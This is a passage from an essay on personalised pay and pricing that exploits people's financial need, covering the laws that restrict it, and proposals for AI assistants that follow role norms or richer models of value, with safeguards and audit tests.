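Suppose two drivers mind an hour's work equally, with v at 20. The value of money, m, is 1 for the first driver and 2 for the second, who is behind on her rent. The first will drive for as little as 20 and the second for as little as 10. An app that needs both and pays everyone the same rate must pay 20. If it can estimate m for each driver, it can pay the second only 10, and she loses everything she would have gained from the job at the higher rate.

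An accurate estimate doesn't always hurt poor people when it is used to set prices. The highest price a buyer will pay is also v/m, so a shop that knows someone is short of money may offer her a discount. Buyers are most at risk when they need a particular thing at once and can't get it elsewhere. If the payday loan were sure to save her flat, Rosa would gain from it even if the fees came to $3,900, so a lender who knew the date of her hearing could charge far more than $1,755.

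In 2023 the legal scholar Veena Dubal, drawing on fieldwork with ride-hail drivers, described "algorithmic wage discrimination", in which companies use data about individual workers to pay them different rates for similar work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) concludes that algorithmic pay-setting is now established in app-based work. Pay might vary with traffic or demand, so this finding doesn't show that apps estimate how desperate their workers are. An auditor could test whether they do by choosing drivers who differ mainly in how urgently they need money and comparing what an app offers them for the same job at the same time.

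In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that retailers could tailor prices to individual shoppers using details such as their location, browsing history and mouse movements. Marketplace reported in *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that by November 2026 online shoppers were increasingly likely to see different prices from one another.

American states have responded quickly. New York passed a law in 2025 that requires businesses to disclose personalised pricing, and a federal judge upheld it against a free-speech challenge (MultiState, *Surveillance Pricing Laws*). In April 2026 Maryland became the first state to ban the practice. Its ban covers food retailers and delivery services (Grocery Dive, 2026) and took effect on 1 October. Connecticut's governor signed a ban in June (EPIC, *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing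 Ban*, 2026), and New Jersey's governor signed one for groceries in July.

New York's legislature has also passed a ban on setting individual prices with the kind of data a company would need to estimate how short of money someone is. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) lists purchase history, browsing history, real-time location, income and inferred household size among the covered data. The governor has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. Penalties could reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

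These laws leave gaps. State bills typically exempt loyalty programmes and widely available discounts, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. Suppose a shop charges everyone 12 but sends a coupon worth 4 to loyalty members it thinks would otherwise shop elsewhere. A member with no other shop nearby still pays 12. If the exemption covers such coupons, the shop can use them to charge more to customers who have no alternative, which it may not do by setting them a higher price. The New York bill also covers only prices that consumers pay, so it wouldn't stop an app from offering lower pay to a driver who is behind on her rent.

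### Following the norms of a role

So far the assistant has tried to infer Rosa's preferences and decide how far to act on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People's preferences change, conflict over time and sometimes adapt to oppression, and the preferences themselves don't determine which ones an assistant should satisfy. They propose that each AI system instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. They accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

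They argue that RLHF already relies on shared standards more than engineers admit, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it for themselves. On their account, the standard for an assistant includes admitting uncertainty about what a person wants. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.

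This would make pressured choices easier to handle, because the designer would not have to learn Rosa's true preferences before deciding how to treat her. Whatever she prefers, a good assistant tells her about the $1,755, asks whether the landlord would take instalments, and leaves the decision to her. The assistant still has to learn something about her preferences to do this well, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

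The norms don't settle the hardest cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to respect a person's autonomy, but they also say her values can take priority over her immediate requests. If Rosa wants the loan and also hates debt, the first norm favours sending the application and the second might favour holding it back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to negotiate the exact criteria, and people facing eviction rarely have much influence over such negotiations. They suggest giving the people most directly affected more say in judgements about harm. A company could ask tenants who have been through an eviction to help write the assistant's rules, although hardship may have lowered what some of them expect.

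### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what a system records about people. Preference data mix values with addiction, passing fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Economists can exclude suspect choices, but Edelman and colleagues object that the grounds for doing so always come from outside the theory of preferences. They propose "thick models of value", which build in a view of what counts as a value and how values support one another.

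In one method, a value is a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who at first wanted a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out, on reflection, to care about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

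An interview like this might reveal that Rosa wants above all to keep her children at their school. Because the loan is only a means to that, the system wouldn't record a liking for loans and could look for other ways to keep them there. Edelman and colleagues also imagine AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much those consumers benefit. Under such a contract, a lender might earn more when borrowers kept their homes.

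Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations. The filter could also remove too much when people are under pressure. Rent money is only a means, but this week it may matter to Rosa more than anything else. An interview might also fail to detect adaptation, since Luis, who had given up on becoming an electrician, might sincerely say that he values knowing his place. A detailed record of what Rosa cares about most would be very useful to a lender who wanted to know how much she would pay to protect it.

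### Safeguards

Edelman and colleagues suggest that people should be able to inspect and contest the values a system attributes to them. Rosa's assistant could tell her that it assumes, based on her questions about fees, that she would rather pay in instalments than borrow. It should ask what she wants before showing her this guess, because someone tired and frightened may simply agree.

**People should be able to correct the estimate of their values.** If Rosa says she would rather pay the fees than ask her landlord for a favour, the assistant should stop pressing her to ask. A housing office can reasonably require proof of her arrears before it pays them, but it shouldn't make her prove what she wants. Her correction should also reach any other service that uses the estimate.

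The service that helps Rosa should not pass its estimate of her need to lenders, landlords, employers or advertisers, and should delete it once she no longer needs the help. If a company does use such estimates to set pay or prices, an auditor can test the system by raising the estimate, holding everything else fixed and running it again. The offer should never get worse for the person. The driving app fails this test, because raising its estimate, m, from 1 to 2 cuts the driver's pay from 20 to 10.

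An app that makes no explicit estimate of a driver's need might pass the test and still exploit that need, if it has learned to offer less to drivers who accept low fares late at night. The auditor should therefore vary those signals too, and compare the offers that real drivers receive.
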